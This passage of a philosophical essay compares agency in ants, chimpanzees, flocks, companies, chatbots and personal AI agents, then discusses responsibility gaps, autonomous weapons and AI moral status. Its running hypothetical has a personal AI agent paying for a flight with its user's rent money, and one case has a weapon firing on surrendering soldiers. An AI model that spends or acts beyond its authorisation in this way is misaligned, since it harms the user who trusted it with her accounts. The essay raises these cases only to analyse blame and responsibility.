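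Millgram emphasises an aspect of agency he calls determination. If he kicks a ball across a car park towards his car, a gust of wind or a group of children may stop it from reaching the car, but if he walks, he allows for the wind, goes round the children and catches the eye of a distracted driver. Agents also have to cope with reasons to change course. A friend of his has decided to keep some time free each week, but every task on her list comes with a convincing reason to do it now. She has to judge which reasons should change her plan and resist the rest. This takes both rationality and autonomy, and it is hard to say how much of her success is due to each.

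A trait that helps an agent pursue its goals in one environment can hinder it in another. An incorruptible official gets things done in a transparent institution, but achieves little in one that runs on favours. Someone who sticks to plans does well where other people stick to theirs, but not in a failed state. Someone who does more of whatever is going well can find new goals when the old ones stop being worthwhile, but easily becomes addicted to drugs.

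An ideal agent would have to stay on course everywhere, so it would need to change how it makes decisions whenever its surroundings changed. Millgram doubts that we understand what this would mean. His example is Zelig, the Woody Allen character who fits in wherever he goes. In a hostile society, Zelig might fit in out of fear, while in a newly founded kibbutz he would have to share the founders' enthusiasm. If his reason for fitting in changes completely, it is unclear in what sense he is still pursuing the same thing.

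This shows that we have no general account of an ideal agent, though one may still be possible. We can grade agency without an ideal, just as we can say that one woman is taller than another without knowing how tall a person could be. For example, we can rank A above D without supposing that anything scores (1, 1).

Millgram's point about environments is harder for them to accommodate. One system might stay on course better than another in an orderly office and worse in a war zone, although neither has changed. Franklin and Graesser go further and say that a robot whose only sensors are visual isn't an agent in the dark. This seems too strong, since the robot keeps its capacities and only lacks the light to use them. But a score for how well a system acts does need to specify the environment. Millgram expects progress to come from studying one type of agent at a time, as botanists and zoologists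 used to study plants and animals, and asking how each type stays on course in the surroundings that suit it.

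## Animals, organisations and AI systems compared

To compare ants, companies and computer programs as agents, we have to ask the same questions about each: what starts its behaviour, what can alter that behaviour, what it represents, and whether it can revise its goals. The first two questions are mainly about autonomy and the last two mainly about rationality. Studying one type of agent at a time, as Millgram recommends, would give us good descriptions of each type but no way to compare them.

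### Why biologists call organisms agents

In *The Concept of Agent in Biology* (2023), the philosopher Samir Okasha identifies two reasons why biologists describe organisms as agents. Some mean it literally, because they think that organisms make choices, overcome difficulties and change their surroundings, and that gene-centred theories leave this out. Others only find it useful to treat organisms *as if* they were agents when explaining what evolution has produced. For example, asking what a cuckoo would do if she wanted as many descendants as possible helps explain why she lays her eggs in other birds' nests, even if no cuckoo has ever wanted that. Biologists can treat genes in the same way, but that is no reason to place genes on a scale of agency.

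Okasha also distinguishes four concepts of an agent. In the weakest, an agent is anything that does something. A rat does something when it moves its paw towards a lever, but not when a scientist moves the paw for it. Beating hearts and dividing cells are agents in this sense. A stricter concept requires an agent to sense its surroundings and change its behaviour in response, which almost every organism does. Economists call something a rational agent if it chooses consistently, as though trying to get as much as possible of one thing. In the concept most philosophers of action use, an agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions.

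Okasha suspects that none of the four captures autonomy, which seems to distinguish organisms from other flexible systems with goals. This gives some support to Misselhorn's decision to treat autonomy as a separate dimension. But the autonomy Okasha has in mind is more like a bacterium keeping itself alive than a robot vacuum working unsupervised.

### Ants that build traps

In the rainforest of French Guiana, ants of the species *Allomerus decemarticulatus* live on a small tree with hairy stems. The workers, which are less than two millimetres long, build a covered gallery along the stem. They cut some of the hairs, lay them across the uncut ones to make a roof with many small holes, and strengthen it with a fungus. *Arboreal ants build traps to capture prey* (Dejean, Solano and colleagues, 2005) describes the galleries as an ambush. Workers wait under the holes with their jaws open and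 seize the legs of insects that settle on the roof. Other workers then help stretch the insect out and kill it.

The ant specialist Mark Moffett doubted this and tested it in Ecuador (*Falling into a trap*, Adventures Among Ants, 2010). He hung a mosquito net over a shrub with an *Allomerus* colony, released a hundred grasshoppers and katydids inside, and watched for five mornings. Every insect that landed among the ants got away unharmed. When he put grasshoppers directly on a gallery and let go, all 50 jumped off. Even when he held them there for 15 seconds so the ants could grip them, 39 of 40 escaped within the next minute. He concluded that the galleries mainly protect ants travelling between the colony's nests.

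*Convergent structure and function of mycelial galleries in two unrelated Neotropical plant-ants* (Mayer, Lauth and Orivel, 2017) reports a very different result for walking insects in French Guiana. The researchers placed one leaf-cutter ant on each of 30 branches, and *Allomerus* workers caught about 90% of the leaf-cutters within five minutes.

The two results are compatible. A grasshopper can jump clear of a trap that would hold a walking insect, and Moffett may have been watching a different species. His shrub was *Cordia nodosa*, and the ants that build galleries on it are *Allomerus octoarticulatus*, according to the review *Mutualistic interactions between ants and fungi*. Mayer and colleagues mention that this related species puts less effort into its galleries. National Geographic's *Top tip do not steal food from ant traps* reports that Dejean has kept to his interpretation, which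 seems right for the ants he studied.

However, a trap can work without its builder having foreseen anything. In Costa Rica, the ant *Azteca brevis* builds very similar galleries, also with holes. Its workers take up positions under the holes only when something disturbs the branch, and they often throw away the insects they kill. Mayer and colleagues think these galleries are mainly for protection. If almost the same structure can be a trap for one species and a shelter for another, we can't tell from the structure what its builders intended, or whether they intended anything.

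The ants react quickly and repair damage. When Moffett tapped a branch, workers appeared at the openings within 15 seconds. When Mayer and colleagues stripped galleries off the trees, the ants rebuilt them. Dung counts restoring something after a disturbance as a mark of goal-directedness. But none of this suggests that a worker represents the insects the gallery will catch next week, or that it could decide to build something else.

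Experimenters could look for such a representation by adapting the devaluation tests used on rats. For example, they could spend a month taking away everything a colony caught. If the ants went on building in the same way, their galleries would be no better evidence of planning than the web a spider builds by innate routine.

An ant colony may be more rational than its individual ants, at least in the economists' sense of choosing consistently. Suppose ants prefer dark nests with narrow entrances, and must choose between a darker site and one with a narrower entrance. Adding a third site that is clearly worse than one of these shouldn't change the choice between the original two. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt found that this kind of decoy swayed individual ants but not whole colonies. A colony pools what many ants have found out, and the rules by which ants respond to one another also help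 keep its choices consistent. So a group can choose consistently even if its members don't and none of them understands the choice.

### Chimpanzees that hunt together

Chimpanzees represent far more than ants do, but biologists disagree about how well they understand one another's plans when they hunt. *Cooperative Hunting Roles among Tai Chimpanzees* (Boesch 2002) describes groups of chimpanzees pursuing monkeys through the trees of the Taï Forest in Côte d'Ivoire. On Boesch's account, a driver makes the monkeys flee, blockers close off escape routes, and an ambusher waits where it expects a monkey to arrive. He thinks this requires hunters to understand one another's roles and to know what the others can see.

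In *Hunting roles in chimpanzees*, Albiach-Serrano (2024) explains why this conclusion may have been premature. If several chimpanzees chase the same monkey, and each goes wherever it has the best chance of a catch while keeping out of the others' way, they may well end up surrounding it. An observer would see a driver and blockers, although each chimpanzee was only trying to catch the monkey for itself. Ian Gilby and Richard Connor argue that this kind of selfish hunting, which happens to help the others, could also explain the hunts at Taï.

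Samuni, Preis and colleagues (2018), in *Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees*, observed 143 hunts. Lone hunters succeeded 16% of the time and groups 61% of the time. Part of the difference comes from having more hunters. If each had an independent 16% chance, three would succeed about 41% of the time (1 − 0.84³) and four about 50%. The average hunt had about three hunters, so groups seem to do better than independent hunters would. But this could happen without coordination, because a monkey that flees from one chimpanzee may run into another by accident, and chimpanzees may prefer to join hunts that look promising. Samuni and colleagues did not test whether the hunters coordinated their movements.

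They did find that hunters who begged for meat received it 97% of the time, compared with 70% for bystanders, although the hunters begged no harder. This looks like a reward for taking part. But in the captive experiment described in *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders*, cooperating had no effect on how much food a chimpanzee received.

Samuni and colleagues also recorded what chimpanzees did after a failed hunt, which bears more directly on agency. Before hunting, chimpanzees often search quietly for monkeys, sometimes for hours. When the first hunt failed on a day with such a search, they looked for another group of monkeys and tried again in 19 of 22 cases (86%). On days without a search, they did so only 10% of the time. The chimpanzees may just have been hungrier on the days they searched, but a state that lasts for hours and makes an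 animal look for prey it can't yet see is a good candidate for a desire.

In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) showed that predators may need little understanding to take different roles in a hunt. Their simulated predators learned by trial and error to catch prey that could accelerate faster than they could. When each predator in a pair was rewarded only for its own catches, both ran after the prey. When both were rewarded whichever one made the catch, one chased the prey and the other took a different route to block it. Neither had any special mechanism for working out what the other was thinking, and their decisions seemed to depend mainly on distances. The predators also hunted successfully when people steered the prey with a joystick.

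The simulation proves that such roles can arise without mind-reading, but it doesn't prove that they arise this way in chimpanzees. In *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, Tomasello (2022) thinks that a chimpanzee takes account of what the other hunters are doing, and even of what they intend. He thinks the hunters lack a joint goal agreed on beforehand.

Tomasello supports this with an experiment in which two chimpanzees were each eating raisins when bananas appeared a few metres away. To get the bananas they had to cooperate, and whoever went for them lost the raisins. Usually one animal set off and the other followed. When a barrier made it hard for them to see each other, they succeeded less often. They still never called or gestured to each other before leaving their raisins, though children in the same situation often did.

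Some findings suggest that apes share more than this. According to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality*, chimpanzees in one experiment learned to let a partner know where to find tools that the partner could not see. Apes of every species also try to re-engage a partner who has stopped taking part in a shared activity.

This dispute affects whether the hunting party is an agent, but not whether an individual chimpanzee is one. Even on the simplest explanation, each hunter goes after a monkey and changes course when the monkey or another hunter moves. According to Albiach-Serrano, chimpanzees at Taï become effective hunters only at about ten and take part in ambushes only after twenty, so hunting is hardly a fixed routine. They can also give up one goal for another, as the animals that abandoned their raisins did. But the hunts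 don't show that a chimpanzee can ask itself whether a goal is worth having.

The ants and the chimpanzees also show that a group's agency isn't the sum of its members' agency. An ant colony is a good candidate for an agent, but a chimpanzee hunting party may have no goal beyond those of its members, even though a chimpanzee is a far more capable agent than an ant.

### A flock, a company and a court

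When a flock turns, some birds change direction first, their neighbours adjust, and the turn spreads. Each bird tracks only the birds near it and nothing tracks the flock as a whole, so the flock has no information of its own that could be right or wrong. The flock also cannot change its aim, because each bird only keeps applying the same local rules.

Suppose a ferry company's accounts show that bookings are falling, so the board decides to sell two ships and the captains get a new timetable. People do all of this, but through meetings, records and rules about who may decide what. The accounts can be wrong, and an auditor can correct them. The board can even decide that the company should give up ferries and run hotels, which would give it a goal its founders never thought of.

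In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit explain why such a group qualifies as an agent. On their basic account, which Laukyte (2017) summarises in *Artificial agents among us*, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it to change them, and the capacity to act on both. These states must fit the agent's surroundings, its actions and one another. Laukyte gives the example of a thermostat that fails this test because it registers 15 degrees, is set to 25 and cools the room to 10. The ferry company passes if its accounts are roughly accurate, its plans don't contradict one another, and its captains sail the routes the board has chosen.

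List and Pettit use a puzzle called the *discursive dilemma* to answer the objection that "the company believes" is just short for "most of the people in charge believe". Suppose a builder sues a client, and three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract (P) and whether the client did what such a contract would forbid (Q). The client owes damages only if both are true.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
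|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but a court that adopted the majority view on every question would contradict itself. It would accept that there was a valid contract and that the client did what the contract forbade, but deny that both were true.

The court can avoid the contradiction by voting on P and Q separately and drawing the conclusion from the results. The client then has to pay, although two of the three judges think she shouldn't. If the court votes only on whether she owes damages, she pays nothing. But the court can't then justify its decision with the majority views on P and Q, which support the opposite result.

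A cleverer voting rule would not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can always produce complete and consistent judgements if it accepts every combination of consistent individual views, weights all voters equally and treats all propositions the same way.

They infer that a group may need judgements of its own, because to stay consistent it must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. Suppose the ferry company's board agreed in January to buy a ship and in March to freeze fares. In June it may have to refuse a pay rise that most of its members favour, because the company can't afford all three. The company's commitments depend on its decisions as a whole, so polling the board on each question wouldn't reveal them.

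This is a good answer to the sceptic, but it doesn't prove that the group is an agent. The court's decision still follows from the judges' votes and a simple rule. A committee that met once, used the same voting rule and dissolved could also reach a conclusion that most of its members rejected, but it would hardly be much of an agent. Unlike a supreme court, which can overrule its own precedents, it couldn't notice later that a new decision conflicted with an old one and change one of them.

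Courts are also a problem for accounts that require an agent to start acting on its own, because a court usually does nothing until somebody brings a case. Dung could reply that once a case is brought, the court schedules hearings and asks for evidence without further instructions. But if that is enough, an AI system that works for hours after a single request also meets the condition.

### From chatbots to personal agents

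*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) was one of the last careful arguments that language models were not yet agents. In its model, an agent's actions and goals depend on its history, the behaviours available to it and its surroundings, and its actions change all three in turn. For example, if a cat learns to enjoy pushing things off tables, the people it lives with soon start putting their mugs away.

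Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded in 2024 that existing language models did not fit this model. They suggested that someone might build an artificial agent by combining a design for simulated characters that remember their experiences with modules like Coscientist, a system that planned chemistry experiments. Developers have since given many systems memory and tools, so the conclusion describes an earlier stage of the technology.

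They also argue that we need a threshold because we treat agents differently from other things, as the cat's owners do when they put their mugs away. But people pick up loose cables before they start a robot vacuum. We adjust to many things whose behaviour we can only partly predict, and these adjustments don't show that there is a sharp line between agents and other things.

A *chatbot that only answers prompts* starts when it receives a message and stops when it has replied. The message can change almost everything about the reply. In a long conversation, the chatbot may also keep track of details such as which of the user's two sisters is getting married. But it won't do anything about the wedding unless asked, and it drops the topic when the user changes the subject. On Dung's account, it has neither autonomy nor efficacy. Misselhorn, however, counts her crisis chatbot as a moral agent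 in a basic sense.

A *personal agent* in 2026 can browse the web, send email and buy things on its user's behalf, through accounts the user has connected.

Suppose that at three in the morning such an agent finds an email from an airline cancelling its user's flight home. It looks for alternatives, finds that the only direct flight is full, buys a ticket with a stop in Madrid and writes to the user's landlady to say that she will be late. The agent acted in response to the email without being asked, although the user had connected her accounts in advance so that it could do such things. It changed its plan when it learned that the direct flight was full, and it had to keep track of dates, prices and what it had already paid for. If the payment had failed but the agent's records showed a booking, it would still have written to the landlady, and the record would have functioned like a false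 belief.

The agent's power to revise its goals is more limited. Chai and Railton say in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) that people still specify most of the final goals of AI agents, which are free to form only subgoals and plans. The travel agent can give up on the direct flight but is unlikely to decide that getting its user home no longer matters. Chai and Railton don't think goals set from outside rule out agency, but they say that natural agents also form and change their final goals, and that this makes them more flexible.

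Chai and Railton also describe agents by profiles, with seven dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They define autonomy as the capacity to exercise the other six without outside control. A system therefore can't have autonomy alone, because it would have no other capacities to exercise. They place a robot vacuum and a sponge larva at the low end. The larva swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef. Defenders of the enactive account would object to this comparison, because only the larva has to keep itself alive.

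How much people supervise an AI system is an imperfect measure of its agency, because supervision depends partly on how difficult the work is and how much harm a mistake would do. A hospital watches its trainee surgeons more closely than its night cleaners, but that doesn't make the trainees any less agents. A lack of supervision also doesn't show that a system originated anything. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless car has to avoid accidents without time to consult anybody, but its passenger still decides where it is going.

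Competence doesn't determine whether something is an agent either, since an apprentice carpenter whose joints don't fit is still acting, while a pocket calculator that never makes a mistake is not.

Supervision and competence are only indicators of agency. We would learn more from something like a devaluation test, which checks whether a system stops pursuing an outcome once that outcome is no longer wanted. Suppose an AI travel agent is looking for flights for a user, and she mentions in an email to a friend that she has decided to stay another week. If the agent read the email and stopped searching without being told to, its search must have depended on what it took her to want.

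### What three accounts imply

Misselhorn's account, Dung's and the enactive one agree that individual animals are agents, but for different reasons. For Misselhorn and Dung, a chimpanzee is an agent because of how it behaves and how it arrives at that behaviour. On the enactive account, it is an agent because it keeps itself in existence, so that things can go well or badly for it. In animals, flexible behaviour and having something at stake go together, so we rarely have to choose between these reasons. A personal AI agent behaves flexibly but apparently has nothing at stake, so the accounts disagree about it.

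In the table, "probably" and "doubtful" mark verdicts that follow from an account's criteria, not from what its defenders have said about the case.

| Case | Misselhorn | Dung | Enactive account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant building a gallery | Probably a goal-directed agent | Probably an agent, with little or no planning | Agent |
| Ant colony | Probably a simple group agent | Probably an agent, since it restores its galleries and nests | May well be a collective agent, though less unified than an animal |
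| Chimpanzee hunting | Probably an intentional agent, perhaps with higher-order intentionality | Probably an agent with a high profile, except perhaps in reflecting on reasons | Agent |
| Flock of birds | Probably not an agent | Doubtful, since local rules predict its movements without a goal | Not an agent, because it has no norm of its own |
| Company or court | Probably a group agent | Probably an agent, though a court starts little by itself | Possibly an agent, as a country may be |
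| Chatbot that only answers prompts | Agent in a basic sense, if it is like her crisis chatbot | Probably a minimal agent at most, without autonomy or efficacy | Probably not an agent |
| Personal agent of 2026 | Probably an agent, with more autonomy than the chatbot | Probably an agent, with some autonomy and considerable planning and efficacy | Probably not an agent, because nothing is at stake for it |

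## What degrees of agency imply for responsibility and moral status

Suppose the travel agent that rebooked its user's flight paid for the ticket with her rent money. On most graded accounts, the purchase was its own action. Two further questions are whether she could reasonably blame it and whether she would wrong it by deleting it in anger. Blame is appropriate only if it is a moral agent, which can act for moral reasons and, on many definitions, is responsible for what it does. She could wrong it only if it is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. Something can be a moral patient without being a moral agent, as a newborn baby is.

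### Four kinds of ethical agent

Misselhorn bases her account of moral agency on a scheme by the philosopher James Moor, who distinguished four kinds of ethical agent.

An *ethical impact agent* has good or bad effects that nobody intended as moral. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has moral values built into its design, as in an alarm that sounds when an aircraft gets too close to the ground. The values can also be bad, as in a slot machine that keeps people playing as long as possible. An *explicit ethical agent* recognises morally relevant information and uses it to decide what to do, much as a chess program uses the position on the board. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, which Moor thought only human beings had so far.

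Misselhorn excludes the watch and the alarm for much the same reason as the cash machine, because their moral qualities come only from the people who use or design them. The watch, for instance, can help a surgeon get to the hospital on time or a burglar get to a house while it's empty. But this only shows that the two devices aren't *moral* agents, since Misselhorn counts a chess program as an agent even though it has no moral qualities of its own either. To exclude the watch and the alarm from agency altogether, she has to rely on their lack of autonomy and intelligence.

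She places explicit ethical agents between two of Immanuel Kant's cases. In one, a prudent merchant does what duty requires, but only out of self-interest. In the other, someone does the same thing because it is right. An explicit ethical agent is better than the merchant in that it registers and responds to moral considerations as such. But it has no will, and no inclinations that could conflict with the moral law, so it can't act from duty in Kant's sense.

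Misselhorn calls such a system a *functional moral agent*, meaning that it processes moral information and acts on the result. *Full moral agents* also have consciousness, intentionality, free will and the capacity for moral reflection. A functional moral agent can imitate the effects of guilt, for instance by becoming less likely to repeat a harmful action, but it feels neither guilt nor compassion. Its status also depends on human purposes and interpretations, so Misselhorn thinks her crisis chatbot would lose that status if humanity died out.

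She also says that the moral reasoning of such systems is limited to narrow domains, but this has become much less true. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, say the best current systems reason competently across a wide range of subjects and reflect capably on moral questions, including questions about their own status.

### Why Misselhorn thinks machines aren't responsible

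Misselhorn considers agency without responsibility "the central mark of AI systems". In her view, responsibility requires free will and intentionality, and functional moral agents have neither. A care robot can therefore make a wrong decision, even for a moral reason, without deserving blame.

Requiring free will for responsibility is awkward for her, because she thinks people would still be agents if the laws of nature fixed everything they do. If free will requires actions that those laws don't fix, a discovery in physics could show that nobody has ever been responsible for anything. If it doesn't, she needs to say what it does require, and a machine might meet that requirement.

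List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that we should look for intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control in a machine, rather than indeterminism or unpredictability. List's test is whether the best explanation of the system's behaviour treats it as an agent that chooses between options and controls what it then does. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, the philosopher Frank Martela examined two agents powered by large language models and concluded that they meet all three conditions.

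If this is free will, it isn't enough for responsibility. A chess program arguably has it too, since it chooses between legal moves in pursuit of a goal, but it would be absurd to blame it for taking a child's queen. List seems to agree that responsibility takes more. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) reports that List requires a responsible agent to be able to make moral judgements about its choices and respond to them correctly, get the information those judgements need, and control which option it takes. The chess program doesn't meet these conditions because it can't judge a move as fair or cruel. Misselhorn could adopt them, but she would then have to show that machines fail them, and some machines might not.

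Intentionality is a better ground for her, but she allows that a machine's quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are enough for acting on a moral reason, so she needs to explain why they aren't enough for being responsible for the action. Perhaps blame makes sense only if its target can understand it, and quasi-beliefs don't amount to understanding. That view is reasonable, but it rests on Searle's claim that a program's states have no meaning of their own.

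### Responsibility gaps

If a machine acts but can't be responsible, perhaps nobody is responsible for what it does. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), Andreas Matthias first described this "responsibility gap" in 2004, as a situation in which nobody controls a machine well enough to take responsibility for its actions. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons. As Misselhorn sets out his argument, a gap arises when a weapon breaks the laws of war and three conditions hold:

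- Nobody intentionally programmed or manipulated it to break them.
- Nobody could have foreseen that it would.
- Nobody had control over it once the operation began.

For example, a weapon might fire on surrendering soldiers. Its programmers meant it to spare them, the commander couldn't foresee the attack, and the operator couldn't stop it. Sparrow thinks that killing in war is permissible only if somebody is responsible for it, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong, even if they break the laws of war less often than soldiers do. This differs from the familiar problem of many people sharing responsibility until each has very little, because in Sparrow's case nobody is responsible.

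The roboticist Ronald Arkin tried to prevent such gaps with a "responsibility advisor". Before an operation, his system tells the operator that she is morally responsible for it and asks her to accept this by entering her name and duty number. One person can stop an attack, but it takes two people to order an attack against the system's judgement.

Misselhorn doubts that anyone can take on responsibility by pressing a button. The operator can often check the system's decisions only against information from the system itself. The operator also knows that the system has passed many quality controls, and so has reason to trust it over any personal doubts. Few people can watch a screen for hours and then intervene within seconds. Misselhorn also finds it unfair to blame only the operator when the programmers' algorithms determined what the weapon did. These are good objections to Arkin's form,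 but the last suggests that the programmers are partly responsible, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody is.

Sparrow's condition about foresight is also ambiguous. If it means that nobody could foresee this particular attack, many ordinary accidents satisfy it. A woman who drives with worn brakes can't foresee which pedestrian she will hit, but she is responsible when she hits one. If it means that nobody could foresee any unlawful attack, it will rarely hold, because people who launch a weapon they know is unpredictable can foresee that it may attack the wrong target. Nyholm's case of the dangerous randomising device, whose user is responsible for the harm it does, supports this reading.

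*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and argues that there is no real responsibility gap. On this view, a system that optimises for a target can't be accountable at all, so responsibility stays with people. Designers answer for the system's architecture, deployers for the setting they use it in, and operators for checking its output.

That division works less well when nobody is left in those roles. Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine a community that comes to trust a particular AI system to settle a certain kind of dispute. People may keep using the system after its owner is gone, and the system or the world around it may change. If it then ruins someone with an unjust ruling, there may be no owner to answer for it. The people who kept using it may be partly to blame, but a responsibility gap is much more plausible here than on the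 battlefield, where a commander chose to launch the weapon.

### Could a machine be partly responsible?

If agency comes in degrees, responsibility might too. We blame a ten-year-old who throws a stone through a window more than a toddler who does the same, but less than an adult. Her ability to foresee the damage and control herself is only partly developed, so she is only partly responsible. A machine in which these abilities are partly developed might also be partly responsible.

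The philosopher Daniel Tigard, drawing on David Shoemaker's work, divides responsibility into three kinds. As Gogoshin explains his view, an action can be *attributable* to an agent because it reflects the agent's character, and the agent can be *answerable* for it because it reflects the agent's judgement about what was worth doing. The agent can be *accountable* if it is capable of regard for others. The travel agent might have a stable tendency to overspend and be able to explain why it put the ticket before the rent, but have no regard for its user. It would then be responsible in the first two senses but not the third. This responsibility profile, much like Dung's agency profile, is more informative than saying that the travel agent is 40 per cent to blame.

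Gogoshin defends a bolder view, on which a robot that reliably follows moral rules is responsible enough to belong to the moral community. The argument is about what blame and praise do. Suppose a man breaks his promise to help a friend move because he wants to watch the end of a match, and the friend resents it. The man already knew that he should keep his promises, but the resentment gives him another reason to keep the next one, because being resented is unpleasant. Since our practices of blame and praise mainly shape behaviour in this way, Gogoshin concludes that they require only good behaviour, which a robot can supply.

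But people do care about the reasons behind behaviour. If the man missed the move because he was taking a stranger to hospital, his friend will stop resenting him on finding out, even though he still broke his promise. We often have to guess at other people's reasons, but this doesn't mean blame is only about conduct. Gogoshin's argument supports correcting robots more than it supports blaming them.

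Misselhorn denies that machines can be even partly responsible, because she thinks they lack some of what responsibility requires. On her view, meeting only some of the requirements doesn't amount to partial responsibility. A ten-year-old has free will and intentionality and is still learning to use them, she argues, while a functional moral agent has neither to develop.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* supports this refusal with a similar argument. Graded accounts describe how well agents use capacities they already have. But whether something can answer to norms at all is a yes-or-no matter, so a system that can't answer to them can't share the responsibility.

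This defends a threshold for responsibility but doesn't show where it lies. Children acquire the capacity to answer to norms gradually. If free will consists in something like control guided by moral judgement, a machine could also have some of it. Misselhorn's refusal is therefore convincing for a robot vacuum that spares ladybirds, but needs more argument for a system that can discuss what it did and change its plans in response to criticism. Hakli and Mäkelä would still exclude that system, on the separate ground that engineers gave it its aims.

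A machine's partial responsibility wouldn't reduce its company's responsibility, though a practical worry is that companies would argue that it did. Two men who push a car off a cliff together can each be fully to blame, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity that people divide. Similarly, the company that gave the travel agent access to its user's savings without a spending limit would be no less responsible if the agent also deserved some blame.

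*A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe 2020) argues that philosophers should stop debating which machines are moral agents and ask how far to include them in practices such as blame. This is useful advice for a regulator, but it doesn't entirely avoid the older question, because whether blaming a machine makes sense depends partly on what the machine can do.

### Moral agency without consciousness

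Behdadi and Munthe identify two main arguments that moral agents must be conscious. One is that good moral decisions depend on feelings such as compassion. The other is that praise and blame are pointless if their target can't feel pride or remorse.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, challenges both by going through four capacities that a moral agent needs and arguing that none of them requires experience:

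- *Action*. A woman can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take her passport to Zurich because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. Semler says the same of many desires and intentions.
- *Moral concepts*. Someone who has never felt pain can't know what it is like. But she can know that people who are in pain want it to stop and that causing it is usually wrong, which is enough to know what she owes them.
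- *Responsiveness to moral reasons*. Suppose a man can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slow one that wouldn't. He has to notice the danger, count it against the quick route and change his choice because of it. He may feel horror at the thought of the injury, but he could do all three without it.
- *Moral understanding*. This includes being able to explain in one's own words why something is wrong, and to work out what follows in a similar case. We understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

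Critics can reply that everyone in these examples is conscious. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that a moral agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though it needn't have felt every kind of pain. Semler concedes that nothing yet has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that something could is partly speculative. But Semler asks why knowing what a headache feels like should help anyone understand the wrong done to a refugee, if knowing the facts about the refugee's life isn't enough.

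This seems to answer the argument about decisions well, but the argument about blame less well. A non-conscious agent could recognise that it had acted wrongly and offer compensation. It couldn't feel remorse, and Semler accepts that theories of responsibility centred on emotion will therefore exclude it. If the travel agent repaid the rent and never touched it again, its user would have much of what she wanted from blaming it. Whether she would also want it to feel sorry probably depends on whether she sees it more as a bank or a friend.

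If Semler's argument succeeds, Misselhorn can't infer from a machine's lack of consciousness alone that it isn't responsible. But the argument doesn't show that any current system has all four capacities, and Semler denies that simple chatbots are moral agents.

### Can something matter without feeling anything?

A being can matter morally, and so be a moral patient, without being a moral agent. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of simple animals that can feel pain but can't make justified choices. Semler's argument suggests that something could also be a moral agent without being a moral patient, and Formosa and colleagues allow for non-conscious agents of this kind. Whether such agents could exist depends on what makes something a moral patient.

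Moral status is usually thought to depend on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) gives a simple argument that sentience is enough. Suffering is against the interests of anyone who can feel it, and we owe it to them to reduce their suffering where we can. Philosophers rarely dispute this, but they disagree about whether sentience is also necessary.

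Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that there is a realistic possibility that "robust agency" is enough by itself. They set aside thermostats and simple learning programs and distinguish three levels:

| Level | What it requires | Why it might matter morally |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional agency | Setting and pursuing goals through beliefs, desires and intentions | Satisfying a desire may be good for whoever has it, whether or not they feel anything |
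| Reflective agency | Also accepting or rejecting one's own attitudes | Desires become one's own in a deeper sense, and one can care how others relate to one |
| Rational agency | Also judging whether attitudes and actions are justified, and adopting principles | One can make agreements with others and, on Kantian views, deserves respect |

The argument for intentional agency as a basis for moral status relies on harms that nobody feels. Suppose a novelist wants her sister to burn her diaries when she dies, but the sister publishes them instead. Many people think that this harms the novelist, although she will never know. If so, frustrating someone's desire can be bad for them without causing them a bad experience. But the novelist was conscious when she formed the desire. The example shows that a particular harm needn't be felt, but not that we can harm something that never feels anything.

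Respondents to an expert survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), disagreed along similar lines. Some thought it more likely than not that welfare depends on more than pleasure and pain, which would leave open the possibility of welfare without experience. Others thought that all welfare ultimately depends on experience, or that robust agency itself requires experience. If robust agency does require experience, the dispute would not apply to any possible agent, since every robust agent would have experience.

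*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) mentions two further routes to moral status without experience. One comes from perfectionist theories, on which developing one's capacities can be good in itself. The other is *access consciousness*, which a system has if information in it is available for directly controlling thought and action.

### Which part of agency would matter?

Dung doesn't claim that agency is enough for moral status, but he uses his dimensions of agency to ask which part of it would be enough if any were. Minimal *goal-directedness* is necessary for any interests based on agency, because something that prefers nothing can't have its preferences frustrated. But it isn't sufficient, since a chess program aims to win even though winning doesn't matter to it in any morally relevant way.

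*Planning* adds interests in the distant future. Death may be bad for people partly because it frustrates their long-term goals, so a system with such goals might have a stronger claim not to be destroyed. But a goal doesn't matter just because it is further away. If winning the current game doesn't matter to a chess program, winning a tournament next year wouldn't either.

Dung finds the most promising candidate in the *intentionality* dimension. A being that can reflect on its interests and endorse them takes an attitude of care towards them, and they may start to matter morally for that reason. This is more plausible than an appeal to goals alone, but a sceptic can ask why, if an unfelt desire doesn't matter, an unfelt endorsement of it should change that. Defenders of the agency view would have to say that reflection creates a point of view from which things can go well or badly, even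 if there is nothing it is like to occupy it. The main dispute is over whether that makes sense.

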